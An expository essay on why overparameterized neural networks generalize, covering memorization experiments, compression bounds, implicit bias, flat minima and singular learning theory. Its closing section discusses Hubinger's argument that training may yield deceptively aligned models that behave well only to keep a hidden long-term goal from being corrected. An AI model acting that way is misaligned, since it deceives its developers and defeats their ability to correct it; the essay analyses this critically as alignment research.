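# Why overparameterized neural networks generalize, and whether the answer matters for alignment

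## The generalization puzzle and the part played by the training algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows. Developers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and then train the network using gradient descent. In this procedure, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces that error. The most common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using the whole training set each time.

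A network generalizes if it performs well on data not used in training. Training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Test error is the share of held-out examples it gets wrong, which estimates true error, the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. The generalization gap is the difference between true error and training error. Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Such a network can fit the same examples in infinitely many ways, which produce different outputs on other inputs. Its inductive bias is whatever makes the learning method arrive at one of these ways rather than another.

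Researchers have argued for a decade about why training usually produces a fit that generalizes well, when an overparameterized network could fit the same data in many ways. People who work on AI safety have joined the debate because a system's behaviour in situations its developers never tried also depends on which fit training produced.

### Networks that memorize

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the puzzle its modern form. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Two of the networks, a small Inception and a small AlexNet, were convolutional, so they applied the same filters all over the image. The others were plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All had between 1.2 and 1.7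 million parameters. The experimenters then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again. They also ran the true labels with and without regularizers, which are additions to training that discourage overfitting: here random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. (The plain networks had weight decay only.)

| Network | Test accuracy, regularizers on | Test accuracy, regularizers off | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
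|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Surprisingly, the networks memorized 50,000 meaningless labels with the same settings that had worked for real ones, and it took them only a little longer. Their test accuracy was 10%, the rate of pure guessing, as expected when the labels contain nothing to learn. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Regularizers mattered more there. Without them, test accuracy on the true labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularizers also sometimes hindered memorization, since AlexNet with weight decay failed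 to converge on random labels.

These results rule out a family of classical explanations. Statistical learning theory traditionally bounds the generalization gap by the size of the model class, the set of all functions that the network computes under some setting of its parameters. The VC dimension measures size as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, while Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels. A bound of this type depends only on the class and the number of examples, so it is the same whatever the labels are. On random labels, the small Inception had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so any valid bound for that class and amount of data must allow a gap of about 0.9. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the actual gap was about 0.14, so it is correct but useless for explaining why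 the network generalized.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of the dispute, point out that SGD itself found the memorizing solutions in the experiment, so the puzzle also can't be resolved by supposing that SGD reaches only a small and well-behaved part of the class. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network.

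A second finding is that test error often falls again once a model grows past the size at which it is first able to fit the training data exactly, sometimes dropping below its earlier minimum. The finding contradicted the textbook picture, in which test error falls and then rises as a model grows. Belkin and colleagues made this "double descent" famous in 2019.

### Wilson's bound

Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), thinks that the mystery is largely a product of looking at the wrong theory. He traces double descent back to 1989 and reproduces it, along with harmless memorization, in simple linear models. His main exhibit is a bound that ignores the size of the model class. Before seeing any data, give each function h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training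 examples, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2n)).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials. For one function h chosen in advance, the probability that true error exceeds training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δP(h), the failure probability allowed for h, and solving for ε gives the square root above. The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so the failure probabilities add up to at most δ, however many functions there are.

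The weights can come from a code for describing functions in which no description is the beginning of another. A function h with a b-bit description gets the weight P(h) = 2^(−b). With n = 50,000, as in CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.01, a solution describable in 10,000 bits has ln 1/P(h) of about 6,931, and ln 1/δ is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by 2n, or 100,000, and taking the square root gives a gap of at most about 0.26. A solution that stores 50,000 random ten-way labels needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per label. That is about 166,000 bits in total, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 1.07. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is uninformative, which is the right result when nothing was learned. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure distinguishes a network that learned from one that memorized.

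The bound is useful only if the network has a short description. At 32 bits each, the small Inception's parameters take about 53 million bits, which makes the root about 19. But trained networks compress very well. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters had a true error of at most 16.6%.

### Does the bound explain anything?

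Sterkenburg and colleagues object that recent accounts appeal to simplicity in place of a proof. In the classical theory, they argue, a theorem connects the simplicity of a model class to a small generalization gap. Recent accounts instead refer to the simplicity of an individual function (its short description, small parameters, or smoothness), and the three philosophers know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good generalization.

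They discuss Wilson's bound, which looks like the theorem they say is missing, and attribute its guarantee to the weighting. But the proof holds for any weights, so the heavily weighted functions need not be simple. Description length also depends on the code. Suppose a function assigns a patternless list of labels to the 50,000 training images, and we design a code that gives it a one-bit name before anyone looks at the real labels. The bound's square-root term shrinks to 0.007. The bound is still true, but it is useless because this function gets about 90% of the real training labels wrong. A weighting is useful only if some heavily weighted function also fits the data, which depends on the task.

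Wilson grants all of this. He writes that any weighting is allowed and that an unsuitable one merely makes the bound loose. He then adds the empirical claim that neural networks lean towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the function), and that the data people care about do too. Wilson thinks this match between networks and data completes the explanation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think the match itself needs explaining, and that calling it Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption look like a rule of method. The assumption might be true because the world is simple or because of how people collect and label datasets, or it might be true only in some domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual bias of networks suits images well and tables of data poorly.

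The objection does not affect the bound's use for a network that already exists, since one can still compress the network, count the bits, and calculate the guarantee. But the bound does not fully explain why training on photographs keeps producing compressible networks, and Wilson describes the understanding of how scale and other factors shape this preference for compressible networks as at an early stage. The contrast with classical theory is less sharp than the philosophers suggest. Structural risk minimization, a classical method that searches ever larger model classes and penalizes the larger ones, also gives a strong guarantee only when one of the favoured classes happens to fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues note in passing that Wilson's theorem is essentially a version of that method.

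### What gradient descent contributes

The training algorithm is an obvious place to look for an explanation of why training ends at one fit and not another. Implicit regularization is a tendency to reach some solutions over others that comes from the algorithm rather than from an added penalty. A model with two parameters is enough to show it.

Let the model's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the training set be a single example with input x = (2, 1) and correct answer y = 5. Infinitely many pairs (w₁, w₂) fit it exactly, including (0, 5), (1, 3) and (2.5, 0), because the only requirement is that 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes w by the step size times (5 − 2w₁ − w₂) times (2, 1). Every step is therefore along the direction (2, 1), so a run that starts at zero stays on the line of points (2c, c). With a step size of 0.1, it goes through (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75)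 and (1.75, 0.875) and converges to (2, 1), the only exact fit on that line. This is also the exact fit with the smallest length, because every exact fit has the form (2, 1) + t(1, −2), and since the two directions are perpendicular, its squared length is 5 + 5t².

The starting point matters as much as the algorithm. A run that starts at (1, −2) never loses that component, so it ends at (3, −1), which fits the data equally well but is a longer vector.

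The same argument holds with many examples. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest linear model that fits the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues used this to show that a model can generalize without any explicit regularizer, but they also found that a smaller fit doesn't always generalize better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest exact fit on raw pixels had a size of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the size rose to 390 and the test error halved.

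"Smallest" also depends on the algorithm and on how the model encodes its weights. An optimizer that keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient moves both parameters by equal amounts. From zero it travels along (1, 1) and stops at (5/3, 5/3), the fit whose largest parameter is smallest. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is itself a product of several parameters. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, show that gradient descent and SGD from a small starting point then favour sparse solutions, those with many weights at or near zero, and that the step size affects the result. In the example, equal and very small starting values would lead close to (2.5, 0). Three procedures reach three different "simplest" fits to one data point, which gives some support to the philosophers' complaint about the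 word.

Far fewer results exist for models beyond linear ones. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied networks of one or two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent reaches exactly the smallest fit when all training inputs are perpendicular to one another, and that in the worst case, with as few as three data points, no such rule holds. Lai and colleagues studied a case between these two, random inputs with far more dimensions than examples. They found that gradient descent ends near the smallest fit but does not reach it. When all d input dimensions vary equally, the distance shrinks like √(n/d), where n is the number of examples.

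For classification, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study deeper networks and the optimizers that developers use for large language models. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all push towards a large margin, which is how clearly the network gets its hardest training example right when its parameters have a fixed size. For gradient descent, size means ordinary length; for Adam, the largest single parameter; and for Muon, the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. The main theorems require a smooth network whose output scales by a fixed power when all parameters scale together. They also assume that the parameters settle into a direction, and they show only that this direction meets the local conditions for a maximum. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*,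 concede that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings. They propose measuring the effect in real networks by finding the penalty that would account for the difference between the loss gradient and what training actually does. The method recovers the known effect of stopping training early. It also gives estimates for dropout, which switches off random units during training, in networks too complicated for a derivation.

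### Whether the randomness matters

In the linear example, the randomness of SGD changes nothing, since each random step is still a combination of training inputs. Many researchers long credited this randomness with much of the success of deep networks. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. With settings designed for SGD, accuracy on held-out images was 75.42%, against 95.70% for SGD. Making ten times as many passes through the data raised it to 87.36%, and capping the length of each step raised it further to 93.85%. A higher learning rate and an explicit penalty on large gradients then brought it to 95.68%.

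That penalty imitates an effect that theorists attribute to SGD, so the experiment shows that SGD's randomness is dispensable but leaves open whether the preference induced by that randomness is also dispensable. But the run without the penalty had already closed most of the gap, which fits Wilson's view that the biases of stochastic optimizers help but aren't essential. The question may not matter for language models. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found that small, noisy batches lead to better final models when training passes over the same data many times, but not when each example appears once, as is common in language-model training. When every batch is new data, training and test error hardly differ.

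The choice of algorithm still matters. Yu (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, found that quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of curvature as well as slope, reach lower training error than SGD but generalize worse. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula in which smaller batches lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect training error. Yet the algorithm has to do surprisingly little for a network to generalize. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that even parameters picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the data will generalize, given enough data, if a much smaller network could explain the data.

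### New examples and new situations

The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images. Wilson's bound likewise assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Its guarantee therefore doesn't apply under distribution shift, when the situations met later differ from those seen in training.

In the two-parameter model, suppose that every training and test input is a multiple of (2, 1). The fits (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (5/3, 5/3) give the same output on all such inputs. For (4, 2), each gives 10. No test set drawn from these inputs, however large, can distinguish the three fits, but their outputs differ for the input (0, 1), where they give 1, 0 and 1.67 respectively.

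*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a similar result in experiments on financial time series, where optimizers with statistically indistinguishable test losses selected different functions. A low test error is good evidence of how a network will perform on inputs like those in the test set. To learn how it will treat a different kind of input, such as (0, 1), a developer has to know something about its inductive bias or test it on such inputs.

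## How much of parameter space a solution occupies: flatness, simplicity bias and singular learning theory

Each setting of a network's parameters is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. An overparameterized network can fit its training data exactly in many ways, and some of these solutions occupy far more of parameter space than others. If training is more likely to end in a large region than a small one, this could explain much of the network's inductive bias. Research on flat minima, simplicity bias and singular learning theory develops this idea using different measures of size.

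### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima, which tolerate small changes to the parameters, generalize better because they have short descriptions. If changing a parameter by 0.01 barely affects the loss, two decimal places are enough to record it, whereas a sharp minimum needs more digits. The shorter description lowers Wilson's bound on the generalization gap.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment on flatness in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on images and speech with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the largest rise in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

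| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Plain, speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
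| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, large-batch training always found a sharper and less accurate solution than small-batch training. They suggest that the noise in small batches pushes the parameters out of narrow valleys in the loss. But larger increases in sharpness didn't always come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while for the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose only ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

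In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic problem, which is that curvature can change even when the function the network computes does not. Suppose a network with one hidden ReLU unit has output b·ReLU(ax) and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. For positive a, half the squared error is ½(ab − 1)², so (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit exactly. They also compute the same function, because multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten cancels out for every input. But the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The box that Keskar and colleagues used grows with the parameters, which reduces the problem, but the rise in loss still differs about ninefold between these points.

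Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either. In the example, the region is an endless strip along the curve ab = 1, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has a low-loss region of infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this measure all the minima are equally flat. A useful measure of volume has to favour some parameters over others, for example those near zero, where training usually starts.

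Flatness can't be what makes a function generalize, since anyone can sharpen a solution without changing its outputs. It could still correlate with good generalization among the solutions that training reaches, but recent evidence on this is mixed. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites many practical reports that seeking flat minima improves test results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM, an optimizer designed to reduce sharpness, often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization. In their synthetic tasks, a tighter boundary between two classes raised sharpness even when the model generalized perfectly. On the theoretical side, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that a bound covering every minimum below a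 given curvature becomes vacuous if the permitted curvature is too high.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), separate two often conflated claims, that flat minima generalize better and that gradient descent favours minima with a large volume. They think it plausible that flat minima generalize badly when data are scarce, which would not contradict the claim about volume.

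### Random parameters and simple functions

Ard Louis's group at Oxford studies which functions occupy the volume of parameter space. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the map from each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. If we choose the parameters at random, the network computes each function f with some probability P(f), which is f's share of parameter space.

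A function of seven yes-or-no inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^7 = 128 input combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Almost all of them are patternless, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full list of 128 outputs. If random parameters produced all functions with equal probability, each would have a probability of 2^(−128). But suppose the network is a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on every input if all seven weights are negative. When each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, that happens with probability 1/128, so this constant function is 2^121 times as likely as it would be if all functions were equally likely.

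A single unit can't compute most of the 2^128 functions. For larger networks, the group proposes

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The reasoning comes from coding. Given the architecture, we could assign short names to probable functions, so that f needs about log₂ 1/P(f) bits. If the architecture itself has a short description, then a probable function has one too, and a complex function can't be probable. This is only an upper limit. It allows a simple function to be rare, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying theorems don't prove that a given map is biased at all. The group therefore has to measure the bias, and since nobody can compute K(f) exactly, it uses substitutes such as how well a standard compression method shrinks the list of outputs.

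A small change in a has a large effect. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If a = 1 and the formula holds as an equality, each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If a = 0.9, the total grows as 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as probable as those of complexity 20. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, conclude that the bias of ordinary networks toward simple functions is just strong enough to offset the growing number of complex ones. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, weakened the bias by changing the variance of the initial weights, and the networks then generalized poorly. This is good evidence that the bias matters, although the initial weights also affect how training proceeds.

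P(f) could also serve as the weight in Wilson's bound, since the architecture fixes it before any data arrive. That would not answer Sterkenburg and colleagues' question of why the data should be simple.

Trained networks don't have random parameters, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also studied SGD, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained standard networks to zero training error many times and estimated how often training produced each function. They compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which here is the probability that randomly chosen parameters compute the function, given that they fit the training data. The two correlated closely, and the same few functions dominated both. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias.

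In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that this conclusion depends on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. Mingard also limits the conclusion to wide networks and studies how it fails when a network learns features, that is, builds new internal representations of its inputs.

### Testing random solutions

A more direct test is to guess parameters until a network fits its training data, then see how well it generalizes. Chiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that volume could explain generalization with no contribution from gradient descent. In 2024 Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks did worse than those trained with SGD, but guessing is so slow that they used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes on larger datasets. In many of their models, the most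 common kind of low-loss solution generalized about as well as SGD's solutions, or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It favours moves towards combinations it estimates to be rare, and adjusts the estimates until it visits all combinations about equally often. The "random" column below gives the most common test accuracy among settings of their base network that fit every training image. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

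| Data | Training images | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

This is considerable support for the volume account. With 600 images, a typical random fit gets 75% of MNIST digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, even though gradient descent played no part in choosing it. With 30 images, however, gradient descent gets twice as many digits right as a random fit, so volume clearly does not fully explain generalization when data are scarce.

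Whether random fits catch up with gradient descent as the training set grows depends partly on how the gap is measured. On MNIST, full-batch gradient descent's lead in accuracy shrank from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600, but random fits went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In a deeper network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. All of these networks were small and had binary weights, so it would be rash to extend these trends to language models.

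Pakman and colleagues also point out that how well a region of parameter space generalizes depends on which new data we test, so it is not a property of the region alone. They therefore treat simplicity bias as more basic, and the large volume of good solutions as its consequence when the data are simple.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as we demand a better fit. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. For small ε,

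V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and λ is the learning coefficient. A lower λ means that more of the nearby space fits almost as well.

When the parameters w₁ and w₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the loss w₁² + w₂² is shaped like a bowl. The points with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, and the points with loss below ε form a cross with tapering arms, for which λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22. Making ε a hundred times smaller divides the disc's area by 100 but the cross's by only about 7.

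For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. Crossings like the one at the centre of w₁²w₂² are "singular" points, and neural networks have many of them. The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling problem, because rescaling changes the width of the valley but not how fast it narrows. In the one-unit ReLU network, the curvature was 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), but λ is 1/2 at both.

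The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over parameters and updates it on n examples. The updated probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For large n, F is roughly

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss at the region's minimum. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 50, and another has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 100. With 10,000 examples their free energies are about 581 and 1,021, so the learner overwhelmingly prefers the solution with the higher loss. The preference flips at about n = 317,000, where the extra loss of 0.002 per example finally outweighs 50 ln n. The flip is abrupt. Around that point, some 5,400 more examples take the odds from about 150 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution to 150 to 1 against it. The theory also connects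 λ to generalization, since the learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) derive a similar trade-off from data compression, using the number of bits needed to describe a model in place of λ ln n. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than five. When the digit's colour was also correlated with the answer, more data shifted the networks from the easy colour cue to the digit's shape. When the images carried watermarks that predicted the answer but took many bits to memorize, more data shifted the networks from shape to the watermarks, which don't help on images from a new source. More training data of the same kind can therefore help or hurt under distribution shift.

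### Estimates in language models

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a language model. Researchers estimate it by starting from the trained parameters, taking many small noisy steps, and recording how much the loss rises. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, described the results in 2024 on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*). In deep linear networks, where the true λ is known, the estimates were fairly accurate at up to 100 million parameters. In language models with about 3 million parameters, he and his collaborators found four or five stages of training that were mostly invisible in the loss curve. Preliminary results for GPT-2 Small looked similar. Murfet thinks the absolute values for language models are probably wrong and trusts the changes in them more. He also said that the link between the Bayesian learner and SGD remains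 unproved.

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, values these measurements but doubts that the theory explains them. The theory's formulas require exact degeneracy and hold when n is enormous compared with the number of parameters. For example, adding 0.000001(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss w₁²w₂² turns the centre into an ordinary bowl and raises λ from 1/2 to 1, but the area where the loss is below ε = 0.0001 is still about 0.22. Real networks have many nearly flat directions and few perfectly flat ones. Vaintrob reports that estimates of λ in realistic settings don't behave even approximately as the theory predicts.

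### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain generalization even if its formulas apply. His reason is that a region with low λ need not contain a simple function. He offered a machine with 15 parameters that computes

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

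Given the single data point (1, 1), the model could learn the constant 1, x, or x⁴, among other functions. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ because so many changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged. Murfet replied in the comments that he wasn't sure.

His doubt was justified. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ. For a coefficient that should be 1, such as θ₂θ₃ = 1, this is because the loss rises as a single square when the product moves away from 1. A coefficient that should be 0 adds θ₂²θ₃² to the loss, which has the same form as w₁²w₂² and so also gives 1/2. The same holds for longer products. The coefficients share no parameters, so the contributions add up to 5/2 for every polynomial the machine can compute. The logarithmic factors differ, but they favour the constant over x⁴, the reverse of what Skalse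 wanted.

His point does hold for a different machine, one with a single parameter w that computes the function (1 − w³)x². At w = 0 it computes x², and the excess loss near that point grows as w⁶, so λ = 1/6. At w = 1 it computes the constant 0, and the loss grows as (w − 1)², so λ = 1/2. A Bayesian learner with this machine therefore gives x² a smaller complexity penalty than 0, although 0 is surely the simpler function.

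Murfet accepted that such machines exist. In his view, λ measures complexity relative to a model, since halving the permitted excess loss requires about λ extra bits of precision in that model's parameters, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a function's shortest program, whatever network computes the function. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize at all, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

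They agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks. Another commenter suggested that this is because larger networks can have spare units. If three hidden units are enough to explain the data, a network with four can switch off the spare one or merge it with another in many ways, and that freedom lowers λ. Skalse replied that this helps only if small networks are a good match for the world. He would rather study the parameter-function map directly, while Murfet thinks the theory's value for now lies in explaining how structure emerges during training.

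## Arguments from inductive bias about deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned, or scheming, if it behaves well in training because doing so serves a goal of its own. Suppose a model's goal is to accumulate gold coins over the coming decades. It might follow its developers' instructions for now so that training doesn't change the goal and the developers deploy it. A sincerely aligned model could give the same answers throughout training. Neither the training data nor similar test data could then distinguish the two models, just as they could not distinguish the fits (2, 1) and (2.5, 0). If training tends to produce one model rather than the other, the reason must be training's inductive bias.

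### Hubinger's two pictures of training

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that training will produce deceptive models by default. He assumes that developers eventually train on tasks so hard and varied that a model does well only if it fully represents what they want. Three kinds of model could meet that standard. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term objective and satisfies the developers as a means to it. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell.

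Hubinger thinks researchers understand inductive bias too poorly to settle which kind of model training favours, so he considers two possibilities. Under high path dependence, the final model depends on the route training takes, so similar runs can produce very different models. His evidence includes a paper called *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which trained copies of the language model BERT further on the same data and found that some of them generalized very differently. Under low path dependence, every run reaches much the same simple fit. His evidence for this includes grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. In his example, a network learning arithmetic does poorly for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cites the Oxford group's finding that SGD and random sampling favour the same functions.

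He leans slightly towards low path dependence. But the BERT result is more relevant to deception, because the BERT models behaved differently from one another on unfamiliar kinds of data, whereas the test problems in grokking are of the same kind as the training problems. The Oxford finding also depends on the strong assumptions that Pakman and colleagues criticized.

Suppose the route taken in training does affect which model results. Early in training, a model acquires proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the developers' objective, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. To reach internal alignment, gradient descent would have to perfect the proxies before the model learns how training works. Hubinger thinks that order is unlikely because each refinement of a proxy helps less than the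 one before, and on hard tasks most of the early improvement comes from knowledge of the world.

At some point in training, the model represents the developers' objective more accurately than its proxies do, and performance improves if that knowledge starts to guide its actions. Gradient descent could replace the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, which gives corrigible alignment. But a pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may follow a person instead of its mother. Correcting such errors one by one takes many training updates.

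Alternatively, gradient descent could turn a proxy into a long-term goal. A model that aims to collect coins far into the future, and has learned how training works, can infer that doing whatever training rewards serves that goal. Everything it has learned about what the developers want then improves its performance at once. Its score no longer depends on which goal it has, so gradient descent stops correcting the goal. Hubinger considers this route the shortest and therefore the most likely.

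The argument is weakest in its claim that the route to deceptive alignment is short. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so each small increase in the model's time horizon would have to reduce the training error slightly. Hubinger supports the claim by reasoning about what the finished model would do, not with an experiment in which training lengthens the time horizon.

For the case where the route training takes doesn't affect the outcome, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. He treats each as a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective, and assumes that only the objective differs among the three kinds. Internal alignment requires a full specification of the developers' objective, and corrigible alignment requires a correct pointer to it. Deceptive alignment requires only the simplest possible long-term goal, however complicated the developers' objective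 is. He also compares how many models of each kind there are. There is essentially one internally aligned model, there are more corrigible ones, and there is a huge number of deceptive ones, because almost any long-term goal is compatible with deceptive alignment. The argument is weaker when the training objective is simple. Hubinger guessed that training a language model purely to predict text would not make it deceptive.

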